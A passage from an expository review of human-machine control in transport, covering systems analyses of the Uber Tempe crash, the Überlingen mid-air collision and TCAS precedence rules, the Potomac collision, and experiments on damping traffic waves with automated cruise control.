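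The state's light regulation, the braking delay and the switched-off Volvo system all relied on an alert operator, so her distraction defeated several safeguards at once. This small common-cause failure is much easier to see on a chart where the arrows meet at the operator than in a list of separate faults.

### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson published her accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004. It treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives orders to the level below and needs feedback to know whether those orders are working. Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a related method for finding hazards before an accident, explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. The Tempe crash partly fits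 this description. Uber's system reported no sensor or system faults on the trip, and the braking delay worked as designed, but the operator failed to do her job.

An analyst using STAMP first states the limit the system should have enforced, such as "the car must not hit a pedestrian". The analyst then draws the levels of control and the feedback between them, and identifies which orders were unsafe or missing at each level. Finally, the analyst explains why those orders were unsafe or missing, given what the controller knew at the time, and proposes changes.

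In Tempe, the software controlled the brakes, but its picture of the road was wrong because it kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions. The operator could override the software, but the car's only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber controlled the operator through training and a ban on phones. It also had a camera facing her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched hers. Arizona was supposed to oversee Uber, but it required no safety plan, so it had little information to act on.

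Stanton and colleagues concluded from their STAMP analysis that the failures were mainly of control, not feedback. They worked from news stories and the NTSB's short preliminary report. The final report makes their conclusion doubtful, because the late alarm, the unwatched recordings and Arizona's ignorance of how Uber ran its tests were all failures of feedback.

STAMP suits a company with a clear chain of command better than a city. Stanton and colleagues point out that it assumes a hierarchy, which may not match how organisations and people relate to one another. Volvo did not supervise Uber, and neither company supervised Herzberg. An ecosystem of cars from rival companies would have many more relationships in which neither party supervises the other.

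### Eight methods applied to one crash

The eight methods brought out different parts of the same event.

| Method | How it works | What it brought out |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | Plots each actor's actions on a timeline | The order of events |
| Fault tree | Traces the crash back through causes that all had to be present | Long, repetitive shifts alone, and complacency |
| Bow-tie | Puts threats and failed defences on one side, consequences on the other | Missed chances to recover; the aftermath |
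| HFACS | Sorts failures into fixed categories | Too many tasks for one operator |
| FRAM | Examines how variations in normal work combine | 7 of 13 functions departed from safe performance |
| EAST | Maps networks of tasks, information and people | The car did not monitor the operator's alertness |
| STAMP | Looks for failures of control and feedback | Volvo had let Uber switch off its safety system |
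| AcciMap | Links decisions across organisational levels | How the lack of standards left Uber without technical guidance |

Only AcciMap and STAMP covered every level from equipment to government. Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which also did best on their practical criteria, such as ease of use. It tied with the fault tree on criteria such as how easily others can check the analysis. AcciMap covered six of seven principles of how accidents happen, but Rasmussen devised both the method and the principles, and the team acknowledged that its high score was perhaps no surprise.

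AcciMap did not capture the principle that a system can drift from safe to unsafe over time. Uber drifted this way when it went from two operators to one while keeping the cars on the same roads. A chart of causes can include that decision but doesn't show the safety margin shrinking month by month. The team suggested adding diagrams of feedback loops to show this change.

The study is weaker evidence on whether one method finds causes that another would miss. The same researchers did all eight analyses with the same facts, so a cause may be missing from one chart only because they left it out. They also published a full list of remedies only for AcciMap. The NTSB identified Uber's weak safety culture, the loss of the second operator and Arizona's poor oversight without using AcciMap. A careful investigator can evidently take a systems view without such a chart, though the chart makes it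 harder to overlook a level of the system.

Analysis methods also cannot correct errors in the information they use. Stanton and colleagues described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB found that the street lights were good enough for an operator to see Herzberg. The STAMP analysis by Stanton and colleagues lists a lack of SAE standards for road testing. SAE had issued guidelines in 2015 covering operator training and oversight, although they set no performance criteria or test procedures.

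### Newer work on automated driving

*A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) extends systems thinking from crashes to other encounters between people and automated vehicles. It contrasts STAMP with older methods that treat an accident as a chain of events, and notes that STAMP can cover goals other than physical safety. A pedestrian's fear of a driverless car could then count as a safety problem even if the car never touches anyone.

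*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that act on their own, still treats the Tempe crash as a chain of events, in which a breakdown between perceiving and acting was made worse by weak oversight. Its remedies mostly concern the vehicle: recognising unfamiliar situations and responding cautiously, blocking unsafe commands, and testing rare events. These would have helped in Tempe, but none would have put a second person in the car. The survey takes a wider view of a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a robotaxi operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian. It counts Cruise's handling of disclosure after the crash among the failures.

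### Who was to blame

A chart with 39 contributing factors can look like an excuse for the operator, who knew the rule against using a phone and broke it. If everyone from the phone's owner to international standards bodies contributed, perhaps nobody is responsible.

One reply is that explaining a crash and assigning guilt are separate tasks. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. A better reply comes from Uber's own records. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, but kept relying on a single operator whom nobody was watching. Replacing this operator with another would have left the danger in place. A systemic analysis can also make responsibility more specific, since particular managers decided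 to remove the second operator.

A more serious complaint is that these methods are hard to validate. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same result with most of the methods, or whether the methods find the real causes. AcciMap has no built-in list of causes, so its results depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, another study of the Tempe crash, sorted the risks into five domains instead of eight levels, and no experiment shows which scheme is better.

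Stanton and colleagues reply that standard lists of causes, which already exist for lorry crashes, would make analyses more consistent. Investigators could then combine many crashes and see which causes recur. That seems right, but it is still only a plan. For now, the causes closest to the crash are the easiest to test. Uber ran its September 2018 software through a simulation of the scene, and the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Investigators can't test stricter Arizona rules in the same way, and the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work.

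Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least a year. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, as Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if Vasquez completed probation, according to ABC15's *backup driver in self driving uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Uber faced no criminal charge, and the human factors consultant Marc Green contrasts the two outcomes in *Death By Uber 1*.

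The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and the federal road-safety regulator. It asked the regulator to make companies submit safety assessments for road tests of systems still in development, and to evaluate those assessments. Those recommendations were still open on 15 July 2026, according to BTW Media (2026).

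## The Überlingen mid-air collision: conflicting orders from a controller and a machine

In Tempe, Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because nobody had decided which of two braking systems should take priority. Airline pilots can face a similar conflict between a controller on the ground and a collision-avoidance machine in the cockpit. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona when the controller ordered its crew to descend and the machine ordered them to climb.

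The Tupolev collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. The main record of the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigation agency.

### One controller in Zurich

Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, managed this part of German airspace from Zurich. It put two controllers on each night shift, but for years one of them had left to rest once traffic thinned out, and managers tolerated this. The second controller left the room about 20 minutes before the collision.

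The remaining controller worked at two desks with separate radio frequencies and radar screens set to different scales. He handled the Tupolev and the Boeing at one desk and guided a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen airport at the other. Neither he nor his colleague had expected the Airbus when the colleague left.

Technicians were changing the computer system that night. Their work disabled the visual alert that should have appeared on the radar screen about two minutes before the aircraft came too close. An audible alarm still sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. A system manager and a technical coordinator were present, but nobody had told the controller what they were there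 to do.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, who were due to take over the Boeing, saw the danger before the Zurich controller did. Their alert went off 128 seconds before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first, and they could not reach him. BFU accepted their decision not to broadcast, since a warning might have caused confusion and the crews might not have been listening. The main telephone lines started working 55 seconds before the collision. The Zurich controller did not answer the next calls, probably because nobody had told him the lines were back.

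To keep the aircraft the required 1,000 feet apart vertically, the controller needed to order the Tupolev down 103 seconds before the collision. He began the order a minute late, 43 seconds before the collision. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

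### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works without any equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. Each aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers such queries, replies with its altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes and the bearing from a directional antenna. Every second, it also recalculates how long remains until the two aircraft are closest. If r is the distance between them and v is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, the time left is roughly

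t = r / v

At cruising height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, warning the crew to look out, when t, the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed, falls to about 48 seconds. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close in height at about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order to climb or descend. Over Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots when TCAS issued the resolution advisories, so t was 7.11/710 of an hour, or 36 seconds.

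The two TCAS units exchange their selections by radio so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its selection, an arbitrary rule that always resolves the tie. TCAS also favors orders that keep aircraft from crossing each other's altitude. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew was ordered to descend.

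The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre. TCAS is designed on the assumption that they will start within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. In 2002 the equipment included a link for sending advisories to the controller on the ground, but nobody had activated it, so pilots had to report them by radio.

### The last fifty seconds

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
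|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Controller starts ordering the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Begins to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent | Controller finishes the order |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says climb" | Descending | |
| 29 | | | Controller repeats the order |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 19 | | | Controller gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
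| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | Controller does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | | Radar first clearly shows the Boeing descending |

The instructor in command of the Tupolev told the pilot to descend before the controller had finished speaking. The collision avoidance system's order to climb came as the nose was going down. The copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out the order, and the instructor replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller ended the discussion by repeating his order to descend. He then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left, and the instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

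The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew reported their descent as soon as the frequency was free, 23 seconds after TCAS had ordered it, but the Airbus was calling on the other frequency at the same time.

Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, rebuilt the timeline from the viewpoints of the two crews and the controller. His timeline shows how little each of them knew. The Tupolev crew had heard both orders but did not know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's commander could hear the controller's order on the shared frequency, but TCAS sounded during the last second of that order, and the BFU thinks he probably never took the order in. The controller did not know about either TCAS advisory. The two TCAS units had coordinated with each other but had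 no information about the controller's order.

### Two safe plans and a fatal mixture

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. In simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft passed safely when both crews followed TCAS. BFU concluded that the controller's late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing to descend.

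The table gives rough vertical gaps for the four combinations, assuming that each aircraft that manoeuvres follows the response TCAS is designed around. In that response, the aircraft starts to climb or descend after five seconds, builds up vertical speed gently and then holds 1,500 feet a minute.

| | Boeing's crew stays level, as the controller expected | Boeing's crew obeys TCAS and descends |
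|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev's crew obeys the controller and descends** | About 740 feet | Almost nothing: collision |
| **Tupolev's crew obeys TCAS and climbs** | About 740 feet | About 1,470 feet |

In fact both aircraft descended faster than this, and by almost the same amount. Each lost about 1,100 feet in 36 seconds.

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, as their training required, and this helped cause the collision because the other crew obeyed the controller. It matters most that every crew follows the same rule. If each crew decided case by case and obeyed TCAS over the controller 80 percent of the time, the fatal combination would occur in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent, of conflicts like this one. If crews obeyed TCAS 99 percent of the time, the figure would be about 1 percent, and it would be the same if they obeyed the controller 99 percent of the time.

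### A warning from Japan and a clearer rule

Pilots had no single clear rule in 2002. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, let them use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO did warn against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but in an annex that mostly covers technical specifications. The Tupolev's own manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but it also described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and listed the response to an order to climb under "recommendations".

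European regulators had published a leaflet in 1998 that advised pilots to obey TCAS when the controller disagreed. It did not legally bind either airline, one Russian and the other based in Bahrain. The Tupolev's pilots had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, but their exercises did not include a controller giving the opposite order.

A very similar conflict had already occurred in Japan on 31 January 2001, when a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747's captain saw the DC-10 at the last moment and dived beneath it. About 100 people on the 747 were hurt, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived. The Japanese investigators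 called for clearer international rules in a report published in July 2002, days after the collision over Überlingen.

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if the controller has ordered something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. NTSB (2026) described the same guidance in the US, where pilots are to respond immediately, even against a controller's instructions.

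### An advisory that can change direction

A clear rule does not help when a crew misunderstands or ignores it. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, for example by ordering a descending crew to climb, but only under four conditions:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
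- Reversing would produce a larger gap than continuing, and one of more than 100 feet.

The designers wanted reversals to be rare, because pilots might stop trusting a machine that kept changing its orders. Over Überlingen, the two aircraft descended together, less than 100 feet apart in altitude, so TCAS never reversed its orders. Engineers had developed a modification for such cases before the collision. When Eurocontrol simulated it, TCAS ordered the Boeing to climb in time to pass safely, provided its crew obeyed.

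Version 7.1 of TCAS improved the reversal logic, and European regulators required it in all airliners by December 2015. The logic still depends on what the crews do. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's pilot began to pull up five seconds before the collision. If the Boeing's crew had switched from descending to climbing only then, both aircraft might have climbed together.

### Washington, 2025: too low for an order

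The precedence rule applies only when TCAS issues an order, known as a resolution advisory. On a descending aircraft, it issues none below about 900 feet. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet that was about to land collided roughly 280 feet above the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's crew got a spoken traffic advisory, "Traffic. Traffic." US guidance prohibits pilots from manoeuvring in response to that warning alone. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the advisory, and the crew did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

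According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audible alerts.

The controller was handling helicopters and airliners together, on separate frequencies, so the two crews could not hear each other. An alarm warned him of the conflict 26 seconds before the collision. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor on board the helicopter replied that he had an aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The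 NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet. When he first reported seeing it, it was one of five airliners approaching in the dark.

The NTSB's probable cause begins with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on warnings. The NTSB also blamed a heavy reliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by eye. It listed the limits of both aircraft's alerting systems, including TCAS, only as a contributing factor.

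The altitude limit exists because aircraft waiting on the ground used to set off advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Many transponders can now transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. When the NTSB simulated the collision using a lower limit and ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the jet's crew got an order to manoeuvre and the risk of a mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) describes other simulations in which a helicopter version of ACAS X cut the risk of a near collision by more than half without any change to the jet's limit.

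The NTSB asked the FAA to study a lower limit and, if it proved safe, to require it on existing aircraft. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on airliners and the helicopter version in the busiest airspace. These changes will take time. When the NTSB reported in January 2026, no airline was using ACAS X and the standard for helicopters was still a draft. A lower limit also carries a risk, because false orders close to the ground could disrupt safe landings and lead pilots to distrust the system.

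Another recommendation was for a way to alert controllers and crews when two radio transmissions block each other. In both collisions, a message that might have helped was lost on the radio without the sender knowing.

### Why the machine comes first

Aviation's solution is for governments and regulators to decide in advance whose order prevails, for the machines to coordinate with each other, and for the crew to tell the controller when it is following an advisory. The controller must then stop ordering the crew to change course or height. When the conflict is over, the controller is again responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from the others involved.

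The weakest part of the system at Überlingen was how the controller learned of TCAS advisories. For 23 of the final 36 seconds, he had no report that the Boeing was following one, and he missed the report when it came. A rule against contradicting TCAS cannot work while controllers are unaware that it has issued an order. An automatic message to the controller's screen would close most of this gap.

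Requiring every crew to obey the same source, whether the controller or TCAS, would prevent one crew from following the controller while the other follows TCAS. There are several reasons to choose TCAS. It issues a resolution advisory only when ordinary separation has already broken down or is about to, so the controller is more likely than usual to be late, mistaken or busy elsewhere. TCAS also had fresher information, because it recalculated the danger every second, while the controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, during which the two aircraft came about 4.4 kilometres closer. The two TCAS units can also coordinate opposite manoeuvres almost at once, while a controller has to reach each crew by voice.

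The pilots had even less information. When TCAS issued its orders, the Boeing looked about as large to the Tupolev's crew as an object 2.3 millimetres wide seen from a metre away. At night, with no visible horizon, they could not tell from its lights whether it would pass above or below them. BFU wrote that it was right in principle to leave the final decision to the pilot, but that the pilot "has no better basis" for it than TCAS. Fitts and his co-authors wanted the best-informed person to decide, other things being equal, but here a machine, TCAS, had the best information on the narrow question of whether to climb or descend in the next half minute.

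TCAS can be wrong, however. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and an airliner carries only one TCAS unit. A controller may also have important information that TCAS lacks. Under the rule, pilots may therefore refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take priority over TCAS. Otherwise, crews follow TCAS even though its order will sometimes be inferior, because it is safer for both crews to follow a slightly worse plan than for each to follow a better one that conflicts with the other's.

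This is a problem for the principle that a human should always have the final decision, which Xu and colleagues want to apply throughout the network. People did have the final decision at Überlingen. The controller was free to give orders and each commander was free to choose, and together their choices led to the collision. The principle doesn't cover cases where two people each make a reasonable decision without knowing about the other's.

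People still have control under the new rule. They agreed on it in advance, through an international body that can change it, and pilots still operate the controls. Pilots have given up most of their freedom to choose during the last half minute or so before a possible collision. That seems reasonable for this task, but the case for it depends on the task being narrow and does not extend to letting a machine decide where an aircraft flies for the rest of the trip.

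### Why roads are harder

Roads already have some rules of precedence. In many countries, a police officer's hand signals override a traffic light. Giving the human priority works here because the officer is at the junction, can see most of the traffic and directs everyone at once. The controller in Zurich had none of these advantages over TCAS.

A TCAS for cars would be much harder to build. International standards make TCAS units from different manufacturers compatible, and airlines can train every pilot to obey the units' instructions. Carmakers have no shared rule for which car should give way in an emergency, and few drivers have practised one in a simulator. Pedestrians and cyclists carry no transponders. Even aviation struggled with uneven equipment. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the Tupolev's airline fitted it only to aircraft that flew to places that required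 it.

Road users also have less time and space than pilots. TCAS gives pilots five seconds to react, while two cars approaching a blind corner at 50 km/h may come into view only two or three seconds before they meet. An aircraft at cruising height can usually climb or descend into empty air, but a car that swerves may hit a cyclist or another car. Two aircraft with two choices each produce the four combinations in the table above, while the five road users at the crossing, each choosing only whether to go or wait, produce 32 (2⁵).

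Braking is the nearest thing roads have to a standard emergency manoeuvre. It needs no coordination when the space behind is clear, but in a line of traffic the driver behind has to react too. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems stop issuing resolution advisories near the ground, where there is little room to manoeuvre and false alarms are more likely, and both conditions always apply in city traffic.

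## Experiments on traffic waves: how one car's controller affects the cars behind it

When a driver in a line of traffic brakes, the driver behind brakes too, usually a little later and often a little harder. If each driver brakes harder than the one in front, a slight slowdown can become a complete stop many cars back. Researchers have measured this effect on test tracks and on a motorway. Their results are the clearest evidence so far for Xu and colleagues' claim that important effects arise between human-machine pairs rather than within them.

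### A jam with no obstacle

For *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008), Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round. The cars started evenly spaced at about 30 km/h, and the researchers asked the drivers only to follow the car ahead safely and try to keep their speed. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in the gaps grew, and within about three minutes a jam of five cars formed.

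The jam moved backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h, the usual speed of jams on real motorways, while the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. It kept its size because a new car reached the back each time one left the front. Nobody had made a mistake, and the track had no roadworks, hill or junction. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the jam to traffic density, with small disturbances growing above a critical density and fading below it. On this view, a bottleneck such as a tunnel or a slip road matters because it pushes the density above the critical level.

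The track was very crowded. Each car had about 10.5 metres of road, so a car 4.5 metres long had a gap of 6 metres, or 0.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The researchers acknowledge that such a short circuit was hard on the drivers. The experiment shows that ordinary driving can produce a jam by itself, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on a motorway.

### One controlled car among twenty others

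Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle. A computer could control the speed of one car, though a person always steered it. The researchers told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. They made three runs of roughly 7 to 10 minutes, each time letting a wave develop for at least 45 seconds before the computer-equipped car began to damp it.

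The car did this by driving at the average speed of the traffic. It covered the same distance in the same time as the cars around it, but with less braking and accelerating. The gap in front of it opened when the car ahead sped away and closed when that car slowed for the wave. In run A, software followed a target speed that the researchers set, unless the gap became too small. In run B, a trained driver did the same using the speedometer. In run C, the software worked out its own target by averaging the car's speed over 38 seconds, about one lap.

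| Run | Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software, target set by researchers | 3.31 to 0.64 | 8.58 to 0.12 | 24.6 to 14.1 | 1,827 to 2,085 |
| B: trained driver | 2.36 to 1.19 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 21.8 to 17.0 | 1,828 to 2,008 |
| C: software, own target | 3.85 to 1.74 | 9.66 to 2.47 | 29.0 to 20.9 | 1,755 to 1,711 |

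Averaged over all the cars on the track, variation in speed fell by 50 to 81 percent, hard braking by 74 to 99 percent and fuel use by 22 to 43 percent. The table somewhat overstates the benefit, because it compares the wave with the best period of control in each run. In run A, the wave almost disappeared when the target speed was 27 km/h but returned at 29 km/h, which was faster than the surrounding traffic. In run C, the control never restored the flow of 2,160 cars an hour measured in the first minutes.

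There were only three short runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the waves in runs A and B came back when the controlled car returned to ordinary driving. The circular track is a more serious concern. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) criticises some ring experiments because the cars are so tightly packed that they all affect one another, which makes disturbances spread and fade unrealistically. On a circle, the last car behind the controlled car is also the first car in front of it, so the controlled car smooths the traffic it is about to meet.

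Run B is the most interesting for human factors, because a person with a speedometer and a target speed achieved much of what the software did. The benefit came from the style of driving, which automation only makes easier to keep up. The other drivers did nothing to help. They knew that the special car would switch modes, but the researchers had told them not to guess which mode it was in. Xu and colleagues hope that people and machines will coordinate by sharing awareness of the situation, but here one car improved the traffic for twenty drivers without sending them any information.

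### How a disturbance grows or dies out

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance in speed does not grow as it passes back along the line. Whether it grows depends on how each car responds to the one ahead. With adaptive cruise control, the car keeps a set speed but slows down when necessary to keep a chosen gap. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe its response with a simple equation. Leaving out the fixed distance between stationary cars, which does not affect stability, the equation is

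acceleration = k₁(gap − τv) + k₂(w − v)

where v is the speed of the following car, w is the speed of the car ahead and τ is the time gap the system aims for, in seconds. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead.

The gap changes at the rate w − v. Taking the rate of change of both sides of the equation and collecting terms gives

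v″ + (k₁τ + k₂)v′ + k₁v = k₂w′ + k₁w

where each prime mark means a rate of change. Engineers then use the Laplace transform, which replaces each rate of change with multiplication by a variable s. The ratio of the follower's change in speed to the leader's is

V/W = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₁τ + k₂)s + k₁)

For a regular oscillation of frequency ω, in radians per second, s equals iω, where i is the square root of −1. The size of the ratio is the gain G, the factor by which the follower's swings in speed differ from the leader's:

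G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁τ + k₂)²ω²)

The swings do not grow if G is at most 1, which means that the top of the fraction must be no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k₁²τ² + 2k₁k₂τ − 2k₁ ≥ 0

This is hardest to satisfy for very slow oscillations, where ω is close to zero. Dropping ω² and dividing by k₁ therefore gives a condition that covers every frequency:

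k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

Suppose k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and the time gap is 1.2 seconds. The left side is 0.144 + 1.2, or about 1.34, so the line is unstable. The oscillation that grows most takes about 40 seconds per cycle, and each car makes it about 3 percent larger. Few drivers would notice a 3 percent increase, but it compounds, and after twenty cars the swing in speed is 1.033²⁰, or about 1.9, times its original size. With a time gap of 2 seconds, the left side is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, and the 40-second oscillation shrinks to about 39 percent of its original size over twenty cars.

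The longer gap reduces the lane's capacity. At 90 km/h, each car needs 40 metres of lane with a 1.2-second gap and 60 metres with a 2-second gap, including 10 metres for the car itself and the distance it keeps when stationary. Capacity therefore falls from 2,250 cars an hour to 1,500. Designers could instead keep the shorter gap and raise k₂ to about 0.78, but the car would then respond more sharply to every small change in the speed of the car ahead, which passengers may dislike.

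Putting a few specially controlled cars into ordinary traffic can help because the gains of successive cars multiply. If one car with a gain of one half joins the twenty unstable ones, the total gain is 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the disturbance leaves the line slightly smaller than it entered.

### Cruise control already on sale

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,900 km of driving. In most of the tests, a lead car changed speed on a schedule while the test car followed with its cruise control on. The researchers then added a sensor delay to the equation above and fitted it to each car model at its shortest and longest gap settings.

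All seven models were unstable at both settings. Putting the fitted values into the condition gives totals between 0.30 and 0.89, far below the required 2, and the sensor delay makes the instability worse. Even time gaps of about two seconds were too short because the cars responded weakly to differences in speed, with k₂ values from 0.12 to 0.34, compared with 0.5 in the worked example.

The researchers then put seven cars of the same model in a line behind the computer-controlled car from Arizona. All of them drove at 80 km/h, with the followers' cruise control at its shortest gap setting. The leader slowed by about 10 km/h, and the slowdown grew by about 23 percent with each car behind it. The seventh follower slowed by 40 km/h, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over.

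Like someone out of the loop, that driver was suddenly in charge of a car in the middle of a braking wave. The wave began with a small slowdown seven cars ahead, which the driver may not have been able to see. A more attentive driver or better sensors in the seventh car would have done little to prevent the wave, because it had been growing since the first follower.

The experiment used only one car model, but the result was worse than the fitted equation had predicted. In the simulation, the last car slowed only to about 54 km/h. These results don't prove that cruise control makes traffic worse than human drivers do. The drivers in Japan were unstable too, and Gunter and colleagues caution that the commercial systems may still amplify disturbances less than people do. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues also found a 2015 electric car unstable, but in simulation a moderately long line of these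 cars still damped some disturbances.

In 2021 Biagio Ciuffo and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also reported instability in their tests of commercial systems from several manufacturers. *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) examined the low-level controller, which turns a planned acceleration into throttle and braking. If the engine and brakes respond late, a car can amplify waves even when its planned accelerations would not.

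### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium tried wave damping in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville. Its members were Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, Temple University and Rutgers University-Camden. They worked with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation on the test, which ran from 14 to 18 November, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*.

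The main account is *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The team used 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues and the rest Toyotas and Cadillacs. Each car had a person at the wheel and two layers of control above the manufacturer's own systems.

The upper layer was a central speed planner on a server. It received commercial traffic data once a minute, but these data were about three minutes old and gave only an average speed for all lanes over stretches of roughly 800 metres. A jam moving backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in three minutes, so a car relying on the data alone could meet the jam about a kilometre before the place the data showed. The planner therefore combined the data with the speed and position that the test cars reported every second. It estimated the current traffic, smoothed out the changes in speed along the road and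 sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A car could then begin to slow gently before it reached a jam.

The lower layer was a small computer in each car, which combined the target with readings from the car's sensors. The researchers could not send driving commands directly to the Nissans, so they built a circuit that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons. The computer could change the set speed and the following gap, while Nissan's system still worked the throttle and brakes and kept its safety features. In the Toyotas, the computer requested accelerations directly. This gave finer control but overrode the car's acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems, so the team had to add separate protection against rear-end collisions.

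Before the test, the team simulated two versions of the planner and twelve versions of the in-car controller in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic. They compared fuel economy, the number of cars getting through and overall speed. For the Nissans and Cadillacs they chose a controller based partly on reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in simulation.

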